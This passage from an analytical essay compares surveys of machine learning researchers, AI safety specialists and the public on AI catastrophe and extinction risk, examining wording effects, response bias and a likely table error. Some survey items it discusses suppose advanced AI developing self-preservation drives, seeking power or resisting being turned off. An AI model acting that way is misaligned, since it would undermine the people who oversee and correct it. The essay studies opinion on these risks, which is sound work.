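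The gap was especially wide for misuse, where voters were more worried than experts. In the German survey, experts thought misuse more likely than the public did. The wording can probably explain this difference. Brauner and colleagues asked about criminals misusing AI, which any expert would have seen already, whereas Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about major cyberattacks and terrorists with biological or autonomous weapons. An expert can be nearly certain that fraud will increase and still think a terrorist attack with AI-designed germs is improbable. Even on a topic as specific as misuse, experts can look more or less worried than the public depending on the example.

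Voters favored slowing AI development more than experts did, but they were also more likely to want AI companies to manage the risks (about 26 percent, compared with 15 percent of experts). More than half of each group preferred treaties and international organizations.

It is unclear how well these experts represent their field. Gruetzemacher and colleagues e-mailed 8,000 authors from the three top machine learning conferences, offered $50 for ten minutes' work, and got 120 participants, or 1.5 percent. They gave the survey's topic as "Societal-Scale AI Risks" in the subject line, but only as "Societal Issues" in the advertisement for voters. The true gap is larger than the measured one if the subject line attracted authors who were already worried, and smaller if it attracted people who wanted to express irritation with the topic.

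Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that experts may have reasons to play down dangers they are helping to create, and that voters may overreact to emotive subjects like terrorism. They don't take sides on which group is mistaken. Deciding that would require knowing the actual risk, which a comparison of opinions can't show.

### Practitioners who think AI does harm

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) found that experts were not positive about AI, although experts in the surveys discussed so far were more positive than the public. The 2025 survey covered 76 practitioners (academics and industry professionals who work on AI) and 212 members of the public. Most respondents were European.

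As usual, the public was more negative than practitioners. Among the public, 83 percent thought AI's current effect on society was negative, compared with 46 percent of practitioners. For the longer term, such as the next ten years, the figures were 77 and 51 percent. But only 33 percent of practitioners had a favourable view of their own field's long-term effect.

Pew's experts had been far more hopeful, with 15 percent expecting a negative effect on the country and 56 percent a positive one. The two sets of experts differ by 36 points on negative long-term effects, more than the 26-point gap between practitioners and the public in Loakman and Lin's survey. How a survey defines and finds experts can therefore affect its results more than whether it asks experts or the public.

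Several things could have caused this difference. Pew asked Americans about AI's effect on their country over the next 20 years, while Loakman and Lin asked mostly Europeans about its effect on society over the next ten. Opinions may also have become more negative between 2024 and 2025. Loakman and Lin also used a convenience sample, recruiting whoever was easy to reach through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts, Reddit and a website where people fill in each other's surveys. Even a random sample of 76 practitioners would have a margin of error of about 11 points. The survey is therefore good evidence that many practitioners view AI negatively, but it doesn't reliably measure what proportion of them do.

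Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners with negative views may stay in the field to steer it in a better direction. If that is common, the selection explanation is somewhat weaker. However, their survey didn't follow people's careers, so it can't show how many others with such views had already left.

The clearest sign of self-interest was that 31 percent of practitioners, compared with 4 percent of the public, thought companies should be able to train models on publicly available data without explicit consent. Loakman and Lin point to a possible conflict of interest, since free data makes practitioners' work faster and perhaps better paid. Even so, 64 percent of practitioners opposed training without consent.

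These negative views probably have little to do with alignment. Respondents most often saw harm in the area of information integrity, meaning whether people can trust what AI produces. The public in this survey was also very dismissive of AI's abilities, with 74 percent strongly rejecting the idea that it could be creative, so their negative views may not reflect a fear that AI will outwit them.

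### Knowledge within the public

Experts differ from other people in age, income and many other ways besides their knowledge. Comparing laypeople who know more about AI with those who know little is therefore a better test of whether knowledge reduces worry.

Brauner and colleagues review several earlier studies, which had mixed results. In one from 2020, Keeley Crockett and colleagues found that computer science students trusted AI more than the general public did and saw less risk in it. In 2024, Ekaterina Novozhilova and colleagues found that people with more technological competence and familiarity with AI also trusted it more. But in the same year, Sangwon Lee and colleagues found that people who knew more about ChatGPT, and people with more education, thought AI was riskier.

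These findings needn't contradict each other. Trust is usually about whether a system will do its job, and someone can trust a translation program completely while worrying about how AI will affect elections. Selection could also explain the students' result, because they chose to study computer science.

About 30 percent of Loakman and Lin's public sample, or some 64 people, worked in technology but not in AI. Their answers didn't differ significantly from everyone else's. A general understanding of software doesn't seem to reduce people's concern much, although a group of 64 is too small to reveal a modest effect.

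In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Most of these officials are laypeople on AI, and 52 percent felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. Officials with more education were more optimistic about innovation and less concerned that AI would make a war between great powers more likely, but they were more concerned about surveillance. A degree isn't the same as knowledge of AI, but this resembles the pattern among Pew's experts, who were more hopeful than the public about some things and more worried about others.

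Greater knowledge doesn't go with less concern in all of these groups, which counts against the idea that knowledge reduces concern across the board. Learning how AI works might still make people less afraid of losing control of it and more afraid of surveillance or fraud, which would fit the German results. To test this, researchers would have to measure laypeople's technical knowledge with a proper quiz and ask them about control specifically, since questions about trust or risk in general mix the two kinds of fear.

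### Public opinion since 2021

Public concern about AI rose while the technology was becoming familiar. According to McClain and colleagues, about four in ten American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 2022, compared with roughly half in 2023 and 51 percent in August 2024. Most of the increase therefore came within about a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

The local officials changed their minds even faster. Hatz and colleagues asked them about AI's overall effect up to 2100. Between 2022 and 2023, the share who were optimistic fell from 37 to 22 percent, while the share who were pessimistic rose from 35 to 55 percent. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent over the same year. Hatz and colleagues note that other events could have contributed, but the timing suggests that ChatGPT and the attention it received were a major cause.

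Pew didn't survey experts in the earlier years, so its figures can't show whether the gap between experts and the public has grown. Loakman and Lin's 83 percent can't extend the trend to 2025, because their question and recruitment method were too different from Pew's.

The rise in concern suggests that public worry about AI won't fade just because people get used to it. Loakman and Lin's survey also points that way: more than half of the public respondents used general-purpose chatbots in their free time, and most of the group still thought AI was bad for society. This doesn't refute the knowledge explanation, because using a chatbot teaches people very little about how it works or how its developers train it.

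## Surveys of machine learning researchers

Pew surveyed a mixed group of experts, so its results can't show what machine learning researchers in particular think, or whether the most accomplished of them worry less than the rest. The best-known attempt to find out is a series of surveys by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost identical questions.

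In the summer of 2022, Grace and colleagues wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They got 738 answers, a response rate of 17 percent. In October 2023, they wrote to authors from six venues and got 2,778 answers (15 percent). The journal version of the 2023 survey came out in October 2025, so its findings describe opinions from two years earlier.

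| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely good long-run outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers expected high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, but the median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 percent. Expecting such machines sooner evidently didn't make the typical respondent think they would be more dangerous.

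The average chance that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share who gave it at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent. Public concern rose over the same period. But researchers' answers to questions more directly about extinction hardly changed, so these declines are weak evidence that the arrival of ChatGPT reassured them.

### How hard researchers think alignment is

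The most direct evidence on alignment comes from the questions about Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable system gives people what they ask for instead of what they want. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the full results. Of the 1,274 people who compared this problem with others in AI, 57 percent called it harder or much harder, and 13 percent called it easier or much easier. Fifty-four percent called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, 32 percent moderately important, 9 percent unimportant, and 5 percent not a real problem.

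These answers contradict the strongest version of the claim that people who understand machine learning aren't worried about alignment. If researchers learned from publishing in the field that alignment is easy, more than about one in eight would probably say so.

However, only about 31 percent of respondents thought working on the problem now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. Another 30 percent thought it was less valuable, and 39 percent saw no difference. Respondents weren't asked why. Some may have thought it was too early, since they expected high-level machine intelligence to be decades away and it is difficult to design safeguards for a system without knowing how it will work. Others may have thought the problem was so hard that work on it would achieve little.

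The 70 percent who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority don't contradict this. The survey's examples of safety research included making algorithms easier to interpret and studying how to spread the benefits of AI, and half of the respondents also saw an example about reducing bias. Someone who works on making hiring software fairer could ask for more safety research without considering Russell's argument.

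"Harder than other problems in AI" is also a relative judgment, since a problem can be harder than recognizing faces and still be solvable in time. Grace and colleagues compared senior and junior researchers' views on extremely bad outcomes but published no such comparison for alignment difficulty. The results of the survey's best question on alignment are therefore informative about the field as a whole, but do not yet show whether its most experienced members see the problem differently.

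Other answers suggest that researchers expected AI to remain hard to understand and predict. Sixty-one percent said it was unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a typical leading system's choices. More than four in five thought that at least some leading systems in 2043 would probably find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Respondents were more doubtful that such systems would take actions to attain power, the only one of 11 traits with a median answer below an even chance.

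Respondents also ranked alignment failures below several kinds of misuse. The survey listed 11 scenarios for the next 30 years and asked how much concern each deserved. False information such as deepfakes came first, with 86 percent calling it a substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful system with badly set goals came seventh, after engineered viruses, authoritarian control and biased decisions. The German survey had a similar result, and in both surveys a low ranking may only mean that respondents thought a scenario was unlikely.

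### What the 5 percent figure means

Grace and colleagues got the much-quoted figure of 5 percent by asking respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Opinions varied widely around the median. About 42 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5 percent chance, while 38 percent gave them at least 10 percent. About 68 percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

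Every respondent who finished the survey also saw one of three questions directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Question in 2023 | Median | Average | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16% | 47% |
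| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 19% | 51% |

The last row is closest to alignment and has the highest figures. This is strange, because extinction from AI in general includes extinction through loss of control, so it must be at least as likely. Each person saw only one of these three wordings, so no individual contradicted themselves. But the survey assigned the wordings at random to large groups, so the difference probably comes from the wording. Naming a cause may make a disaster easier to imagine and so seem more likely, just as people might give a higher chance to a flight being delayed by fog than to it being delayed for any reason.

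### Whether experience lowers the estimate

If knowledge of machine learning reduces concern, the most accomplished researchers should give the lowest estimates of the chance of extremely bad outcomes. The table shows the share of each group that put this chance at 5 percent or more in 2023.

| Group | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| 100 or more citations | 62.3% |
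| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| Started a PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started a PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started a PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| 5 or more years in current field | 54.4% |
| 10 or more years in current field | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years in current field | 48.0% |

Citation counts make almost no difference. Even researchers with at least 10,000 citations were within two points of the sample as a whole. When people started their PhD makes little difference either.

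Years in the field is the only measure clearly associated with lower concern. This fits the knowledge explanation, but it could also result from selection, if worried people leave the field, or from a difference between generations. Even among researchers with 20 or more years in the field, almost half saw at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

The fall could also be partly due to chance. Grace and colleagues don't report how many people are in each row, but the most experienced group may be small, since the median respondent had worked in their area for five years. A separate breakdown of timing forecasts by time in the field covered only 208 people. If 50 people had 20 or more years' experience, the margin of error on their 48 percent would be about 14 points, more than the 10-point gap between them and everyone else.

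Whether researchers work in industry or academia seems to matter little. In both groups, the median estimate was 5 percent for the chance of an extremely bad outcome and 5 percent when the question was about extinction. This counts only weakly against a simple version of the incentive explanation. People tend to give round numbers, so two groups can have the same median even if one contains many more worried people. "Industry" is also a broad category that covers both developers of frontier models and people who detect card fraud for banks.

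Where people studied made more difference than their employer. On the extinction question, the median was 10 percent for researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia and 5 percent for those with degrees from Europe or North America. None of the four explanations obviously predicts this.

### Researchers who have thought about the risks

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The median answer to the extinction question was 9 percent among those who had thought about these impacts "a lot" or "a great deal", and 5 percent among those who had thought about them "a little" or "very little".

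The figures for extremely bad outcomes are harder to interpret, because two tables in the journal article contradict each other. According to one, 71 percent of people who had thought more put the chance of such outcomes above 10 percent, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought less. According to the other, the median was 5 percent in both groups. If 71 percent of a group gave a chance above 10 percent, the group's median must also be above 10 percent.

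The 71 percent also doesn't fit the results for the whole sample. The two groups had 1,113 and 621 members, so together they would have included about 1,000 people who gave more than 10 percent. But only about 1,030 people in the entire sample gave at least 10 percent. So only about 3 percent of the 970 or so respondents outside these two groups, who had presumably thought about the subject a moderate amount, could have given at least 10 percent.

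The likeliest explanation is that two numbers have changed places. The first table also puts the share of the more thoughtful group who gave extremely *good* outcomes more than 10 percent at 41 percent, although this group's median for such outcomes was 15. Swapping the 41 and the 71 removes both contradictions. It also brings the share giving a high chance to extremely bad outcomes to 38.5 percent across the two groups, almost exactly the 38 percent in the full sample. (The fit is best if the table counted people who answered exactly 10 percent.)

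If this is right, the true comparison is 41 percent against 34, a modest difference. In the *FAQ*, Grace describes the numbers from people who had thought more as "similar and somewhat higher", which fits 41 much better than 71. The correction is inferred from the published tables, not from a recount of the answers. A recount should be possible, since the anonymized data are public and AI Impacts released a reanalysis with open-source code in December 2024. Until someone publishes one, the 71 percent figure is poor evidence that thinking about AI risk doubles concern.

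On either reading, the researchers who had thought most about the subject were at least as worried as the others. This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that initial concern fades with reflection, although their worry may have led them to think more about it.

### What researchers think of other people's fears

Many machine learning researchers accept the knowledge explanation for other people's concern. The 2023 survey asked 671 of them how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. Fifty-five percent answered "almost entirely" (11 percent) or "to a large extent" (44 percent), while 17 percent answered "not much" or "hardly at all". In 2022, 59 percent gave one of the first two answers.

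This is compatible with the same survey's estimates of catastrophe, though the two seem to conflict. The question didn't specify whose concerns it meant, and Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents had the general public in mind. A researcher might think that people fear AI because they imagine chatbots are hostile, and still see a 10 percent chance of disaster for quite different reasons. The answers show that researchers think the public misunderstands AI, which may well be true, but not that researchers think there is nothing to fear.

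### The dispute over framing and funding

Several researchers objected to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, who had declined to take part, told Scientific American that not every AI researcher accepts the questions' assumption that high-level machine intelligence will be built. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

This is a fair criticism of the question about extremely bad outcomes. A person who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 5 percent chance of disaster if they do, sees only a 1 percent chance of disaster from them overall. But the three extinction questions didn't include the assumption, and their median answers were 5 or 10 percent, so the concern doesn't seem to disappear without it.

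Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it encouraged speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen, and drew attention away from more urgent problems. Respondents gave the highest estimates when the question named a mechanism, human inability to control AI. This suggests that a more specific question wouldn't necessarily have produced lower estimates, though "inability to control" is still vague about what the AI would do.

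People can also give very different probabilities depending on the format of the question. In a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, laypeople's estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace argues in the *FAQ* that the effect of format is unlikely to explain her results. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million and wants to write a whole number would probably write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also answered 10 percent or more, which is even harder to explain as an attempt to write a tiny number.

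The other complaint was about funding. The journal article lists Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as funders, and AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use resources to do as much good as possible, and many of its members consider AI an existential threat. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement, said that some people in AI were uncomfortable with the movement's focus on existential risk.

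Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues held a range of views. She adds in the *FAQ* that funding for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money went to respondents to reduce nonresponse bias, and she says it would be strange to spend $100,000 on that and then feel obliged to introduce bias.

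This is a good answer to the suspicion that someone skewed the results. Funders can also influence which questions get asked, and people who cared mainly about discrimination would have asked about other things. That could affect how much attention extinction gets, but it wouldn't explain why so many researchers put the risk at 5 percent or more when asked.

### How much the missing 85 percent matter

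A more serious worry is that concerned researchers may have been more willing to respond. In the comments on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the commenter lilly pointed out that some leading medical journals want response rates of at least 60 percent, and suggested contacting fewer people and offering each $100. Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before, and "if anything it lowered the response rate".

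Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tried to estimate how large the bias could be. About 40 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or something similarly bad. Christiano estimated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as the others, the true share might be about 20 percent. He considered a factor of three implausible because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. He thought a factor of about 1.5 was more realistic, since it was similar to the differences between groups such as academics and industry researchers. The true share would then be about 30 percent, or 50 percent if less worried researchers were the ones more likely to respond.

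The same arithmetic shows that the 5 percent median is sensitive to response bias. About 58 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5 percent or more. If these people were 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, only half of all researchers would give a chance that high, and any stronger bias would put the true median below 5 percent. A bias that Christiano found realistic would be enough to do this. At least 64 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes some chance, so for the true median to be zero, people who saw a risk would have to have been about 1.8 times as likely to respond as people who saw none.

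AI Impacts gives several reasons to think the bias was small. Among people who had given the subject little or no thought, the median answer to the extinction questions was also 5 percent, and these people are unlikely to have taken the survey out of fear of AI. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end, so few can have quit at the extinction questions. Even if the 5 percent who quit had all been the least worried, the median answer would still have been 5 percent.

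These checks deal better with an excess of worried respondents than with a shortage of irritated sceptics. A sceptic who recognized the survey from earlier years could have deleted the invitation without opening it. In 2024, Grace gave people who didn't want to take part a link for explaining why, and 12 used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the effects they expected such research to have, such as drawing attention away from present risks to long-term ones. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common that attitude is.

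Margaret Mitchell suspected that the survey attracted junior people because they get fewer e-mails. She was partly right, since researchers with at least 1,000 citations were less likely to respond. But this is unlikely to have inflated the level of concern the survey found, because the highly cited researchers who responded were about as worried as the other respondents.

### Other surveys of researchers

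In surveys by other teams, many researchers see some risk of catastrophe, but the size of the risk they report varies between surveys. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, about 20 percent of those they invited. Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent to Zhang's survey gave extremely bad outcomes a 2 percent chance and extremely good ones 20 percent.

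Two percent is less than half of what Grace found in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Researchers' concern may have dipped in 2019 and then recovered, but it seems at least as likely that the surveys differed in who answered or in what respondents had read just before the question. Either way, it is safer to describe the typical answer as somewhere in the low single digits, with a large minority far above it, than to treat 5 percent as the settled opinion of the field.

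A 2022 survey by Julian Michael and colleagues covered people who had published at conferences on computational linguistics, the part of AI that deals with human language and the field closest to today's chatbots. Of the 327 who took part, 36 percent agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 64 percent disagreed.

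The question differed from those in the AI Impacts surveys, so the answers don't necessarily show less concern. "Plausible" doesn't correspond to any particular probability, and someone who sees a 3 percent chance of something could reasonably agree or disagree that it is plausible. The statement was also limited to decisions made by AI, which excludes a terrorist using AI to design a virus, and to the period up to 2100. Only about 5 percent of the target population answered, so nonresponse was an even bigger problem than in Grace's survey.

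In 2023, the polling firm Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors a much looser question, how they felt about where "we will land with AI in the end". Seventy-two percent were somewhat or extremely optimistic, and 17 percent were pessimistic. The optimistic share is close to the 68 percent of Grace's respondents who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Many of those respondents also saw a 5 percent risk of something like extinction, so the professors' optimism is weak evidence of how they would have answered a question about catastrophe.

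In 2025, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London published a survey of about 4,250 AI researchers, 53 percent more than Grace's. In the *FAQ*, Grace criticizes it for a response rate of 4 percent, an unclear choice of whom to invite, and the exclusion of about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. She was defending her own survey, but a low response rate does leave more room for one side to be over-represented. A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct such an imbalance, so size alone is no reason to prefer the London survey where the two disagree.

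### Evidence since 2023

Nearly all of these answers date from before 2024, and AI has changed a lot since then. Grace ran another survey in 2024, but she still described its results as "coming soon" in the *FAQ* of 31 October 2025.

Some evidence suggests that researchers have become more cautious. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). In October 2023, Grace and colleagues had asked 675 researchers what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower pace, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one. Because the 2026 result concerns policy preferences and the 2023 question concerned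 optimism, the difference between 35 percent and more than half doesn't measure a rise in concern. Researchers might also want a slower pace to protect jobs or give schools time to adapt, so wanting one doesn't show that they think alignment is hard.

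## Machine learning researchers compared with AI safety specialists

Many safety specialists have trained models and published on machine learning, yet they worry about the technology far more than most other machine learning researchers do. Field asked both groups the same questions.

Field e-mailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at NeurIPS, and about 10 percent replied. Of the 111 respondents, roughly 66 percent were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety specialists. Most of the specialists came from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the survey and where Field was working when he ran it.

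There were probably only eight specialists, fewer than 9 percent of 111 suggests, because the career percentages fit a total of 86 answers. The specialists' average scores are all whole numbers divided by seven (1.57, for example, is 11 divided by 7), so apparently only seven of them rated the statements below.

The scale ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

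| Statement | Safety specialists | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
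| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Specialists and academics differ by 1.7 points on the first statement. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only seven specialists, because the margin of error on their average is about one point. A bigger problem is that seven people, most of them from one fellowship, can't represent everyone who works on AI safety.

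Industry researchers were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, which fits the incentive explanation. But there were only about 14 of them, and they were also the firmest in rejecting the idea that safety work wastes time.

The specialists and the others came fairly close to agreeing that advanced AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation. They disagreed much more about whether people could switch off a badly behaved AI and whether existing methods can lead to AGI. A researcher who thinks AGI will need new ideas could accept everything the specialists believe about how it would behave and still see no reason to worry now. The two sides would then be disagreeing about the future of machine learning, on which both can claim some expertise.

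Calling a risk overstated is also a judgment about what other people claim. Overall, 43 percent of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both statements. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent and keeps hearing others put it at 50 percent could easily agree with both.

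### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field divides the answers into two world views. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also want AGI sooner. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect it to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they think researchers should be concerned. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the statement that we can always turn AIs off at 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted anyone to build AGI.

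He found these clusters by linking pairs of beliefs whose correlation was at least 0.25, which is a low threshold. Two beliefs correlated at that level share only about 6 percent of their variation, so many people must have combined beliefs from both clusters. Some of the links are also nearly automatic, because anyone who thinks the risks are overstated is less likely to say that researchers should be concerned about them. The field may contain a spread of opinion with two loose tendencies rather than two camps.

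The correlations also can't show whether picturing AI as a tool makes people calm or the reverse.

### Whether unfamiliarity explains the doubts

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with alignment research than from disagreement with its premises. One of his main pieces of evidence is that people who knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the tendency of capable systems to protect themselves and acquire resources whatever their task) were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated.

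The correlation was weak, at −0.23, and the seven specialists, who knew the vocabulary and strongly rejected the statement, probably account for much of it. If they all knew the term fairly well or better, a rough calculation from the published averages gives a correlation of about −0.1 or closer to zero among everyone else. Confirming this would require Field's raw data. If it is right, knowing the term had very little to do with how worried the other researchers were.

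The gap for "scalable oversight" shrinks in a similar way. Of the people who knew this term, 15 percent thought we can always turn off an AI, against 41 percent of the others. That 15 percent was probably only three or four people out of 20 to 26. None of the seven specialists can have agreed with the statement, because their average of 1.29 is too low to include even one 4. If all seven knew the term, leaving them out raises the 15 percent to between 20 and 25 percent. A gap remains, but it is based on fewer than 20 people who knew the term.

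People can also hold the safety field's ideas without knowing its vocabulary. Although 63 percent of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, 51 percent agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs, which is much of what the term covers. So at least 14 percent held the belief but had at most heard of the term. People who know the idea well can still argue about it. In a reply to a critic, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use instrumental convergence as one of their challenges to the hope, which the critic had defended, that humanity will survive powerful AI by aligning it.

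At least 37 percent of the experts Field surveyed, and probably many more, had heard of instrumental convergence, though he writes in his abstract that only 21 percent had. In his detailed results, 21 percent is the share who knew the concept a fair amount or well. About 16 percent more knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63 percent had heard of it without knowing more.

One of his results does support the claim that people who know machine learning best worry least. The AI safety specialists were slightly less familiar than the others with machine learning terms, especially difficult ones such as "Markov random fields". This is weak evidence, since he tested a handful of people on four terms. And although academics knew "empirical risk minimization" (choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on its training data) better than the sample as a whole, they were no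 more sceptical than people in industry.

### A randomized reading test

If people are sceptical because they haven't met the arguments, showing them the arguments should make them less sceptical. Field tested this by randomly giving each respondent one of four short texts. One was an excerpt in which Stuart Russell summarizes the alignment problem. Another was Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a well-known warning that focuses on other technologies. The third came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", which describes a vivid near-future scenario. The fourth, used as a baseline, was a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which doesn't discuss AGI or extinction. Everyone rated the same statements before and after reading.

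Readers' answers shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough for Field to conclude that the texts had any effect. Readers rated Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but it didn't clearly change more minds than the others. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the test could easily have missed an average shift of a third of a point. Five minutes of reading is also very little compared with the years specialists spend on the subject.

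Field takes the small shifts as a sign of robust world views, and suggests that people may be defensive about their beliefs. This fits poorly with his conclusion about unfamiliarity, because someone who has never come across an argument should be easier to persuade than someone who has considered it and disagrees.

Some of the written comments sound like disagreement. One respondent objected to extrapolating from a graph, noting that Moore's law (the steady shrinking of computer components), if extrapolated, would eventually produce transistors smaller than the Planck length, the smallest distance physicists consider meaningful. This person had understood an argument for expecting rapid progress and thought it was bad. Learning the term "instrumental convergence" wouldn't have answered the objection, because the term concerns how advanced AI would behave, not how soon anyone will build it.

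### How much risk specialists see

Scores from 1 to 5 don't show how large the specialists think the risk is. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group focused on AI risk, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. The recipients included staff at his institute, OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He got 44 replies.

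Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20 percent when the cause was too little technical research on AI safety, and 30 percent when the cause was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, which is close to a definition of misalignment. Individual answers ranged from about 2 to 98 percent.

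These medians are far above the 5 to 10 percent that machine learning researchers gave for extinction or disempowerment in 2023, but Bensinger asked about a much broader outcome: a future drastically less valuable than it could have been. Human extinction would certainly qualify, and a future in which everyone lives comfortably on Earth when they could have flourished across the galaxy arguably would too. One respondent was unsure whether to count the second kind of future, and gave an estimate between the two they would have given with and without it.

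In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organizations would give more than a 10 percent chance to a statement much like his first question. In the survey, only 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers from those organizations (58 percent) did so. Technical work didn't seem to reduce concern, since 10 of the 15 technical safety researchers were above 10 percent, compared with one of the other four. With so few respondents, though, two different answers could change this comparison considerably.

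Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) surveyed a similar group in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers at safety and governance organizations, and 75 (56 percent) replied. Their public summary omits the respondents' overall risk estimates, but Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports them from the unpublished paper. The median respondent estimated about a 10 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe, or about 25 percent if nobody made a directed effort to prevent one.

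The specialists' median of 10 percent equals machine learning researchers' 2023 median on the question that included human inability to control AI, and is twice their median on the more general wordings. By this measure, the typical specialist and the typical machine learning researcher are much closer than Field's averages suggest. The years and questions differ, so the two groups may not have had equal medians, but a factor of two is small compared with the range of the specialists' answers, which ran from 0.1 to 100 percent.

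The difference between 10 and 25 percent suggests that these specialists expected safety work to remove more than half of the risk. A low estimate from one of them therefore doesn't mean she thinks alignment is easy.

Much of the specialists' concern was about risks other than misalignment. Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to suppose AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how it had probably happened. Three of the five scenarios involved AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, and the other two were war and deliberate misuse. The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios 50 percent in total. Combined with the overall estimate of 10 percent, this implies a risk of very roughly 5 percent from misaligned AI.

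### Builders who expected general AI

Some technically trained people outside AI safety have also reported high risks. Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Dafoe and Russell preferred this survey to Etzioni's, though they cited only its results for highly cited researchers. Respondents assumed that machines able to do most human jobs would exist at some point, then assigned probabilities totaling 100 percent to five long-run outcomes. They also estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of such machines first existing.

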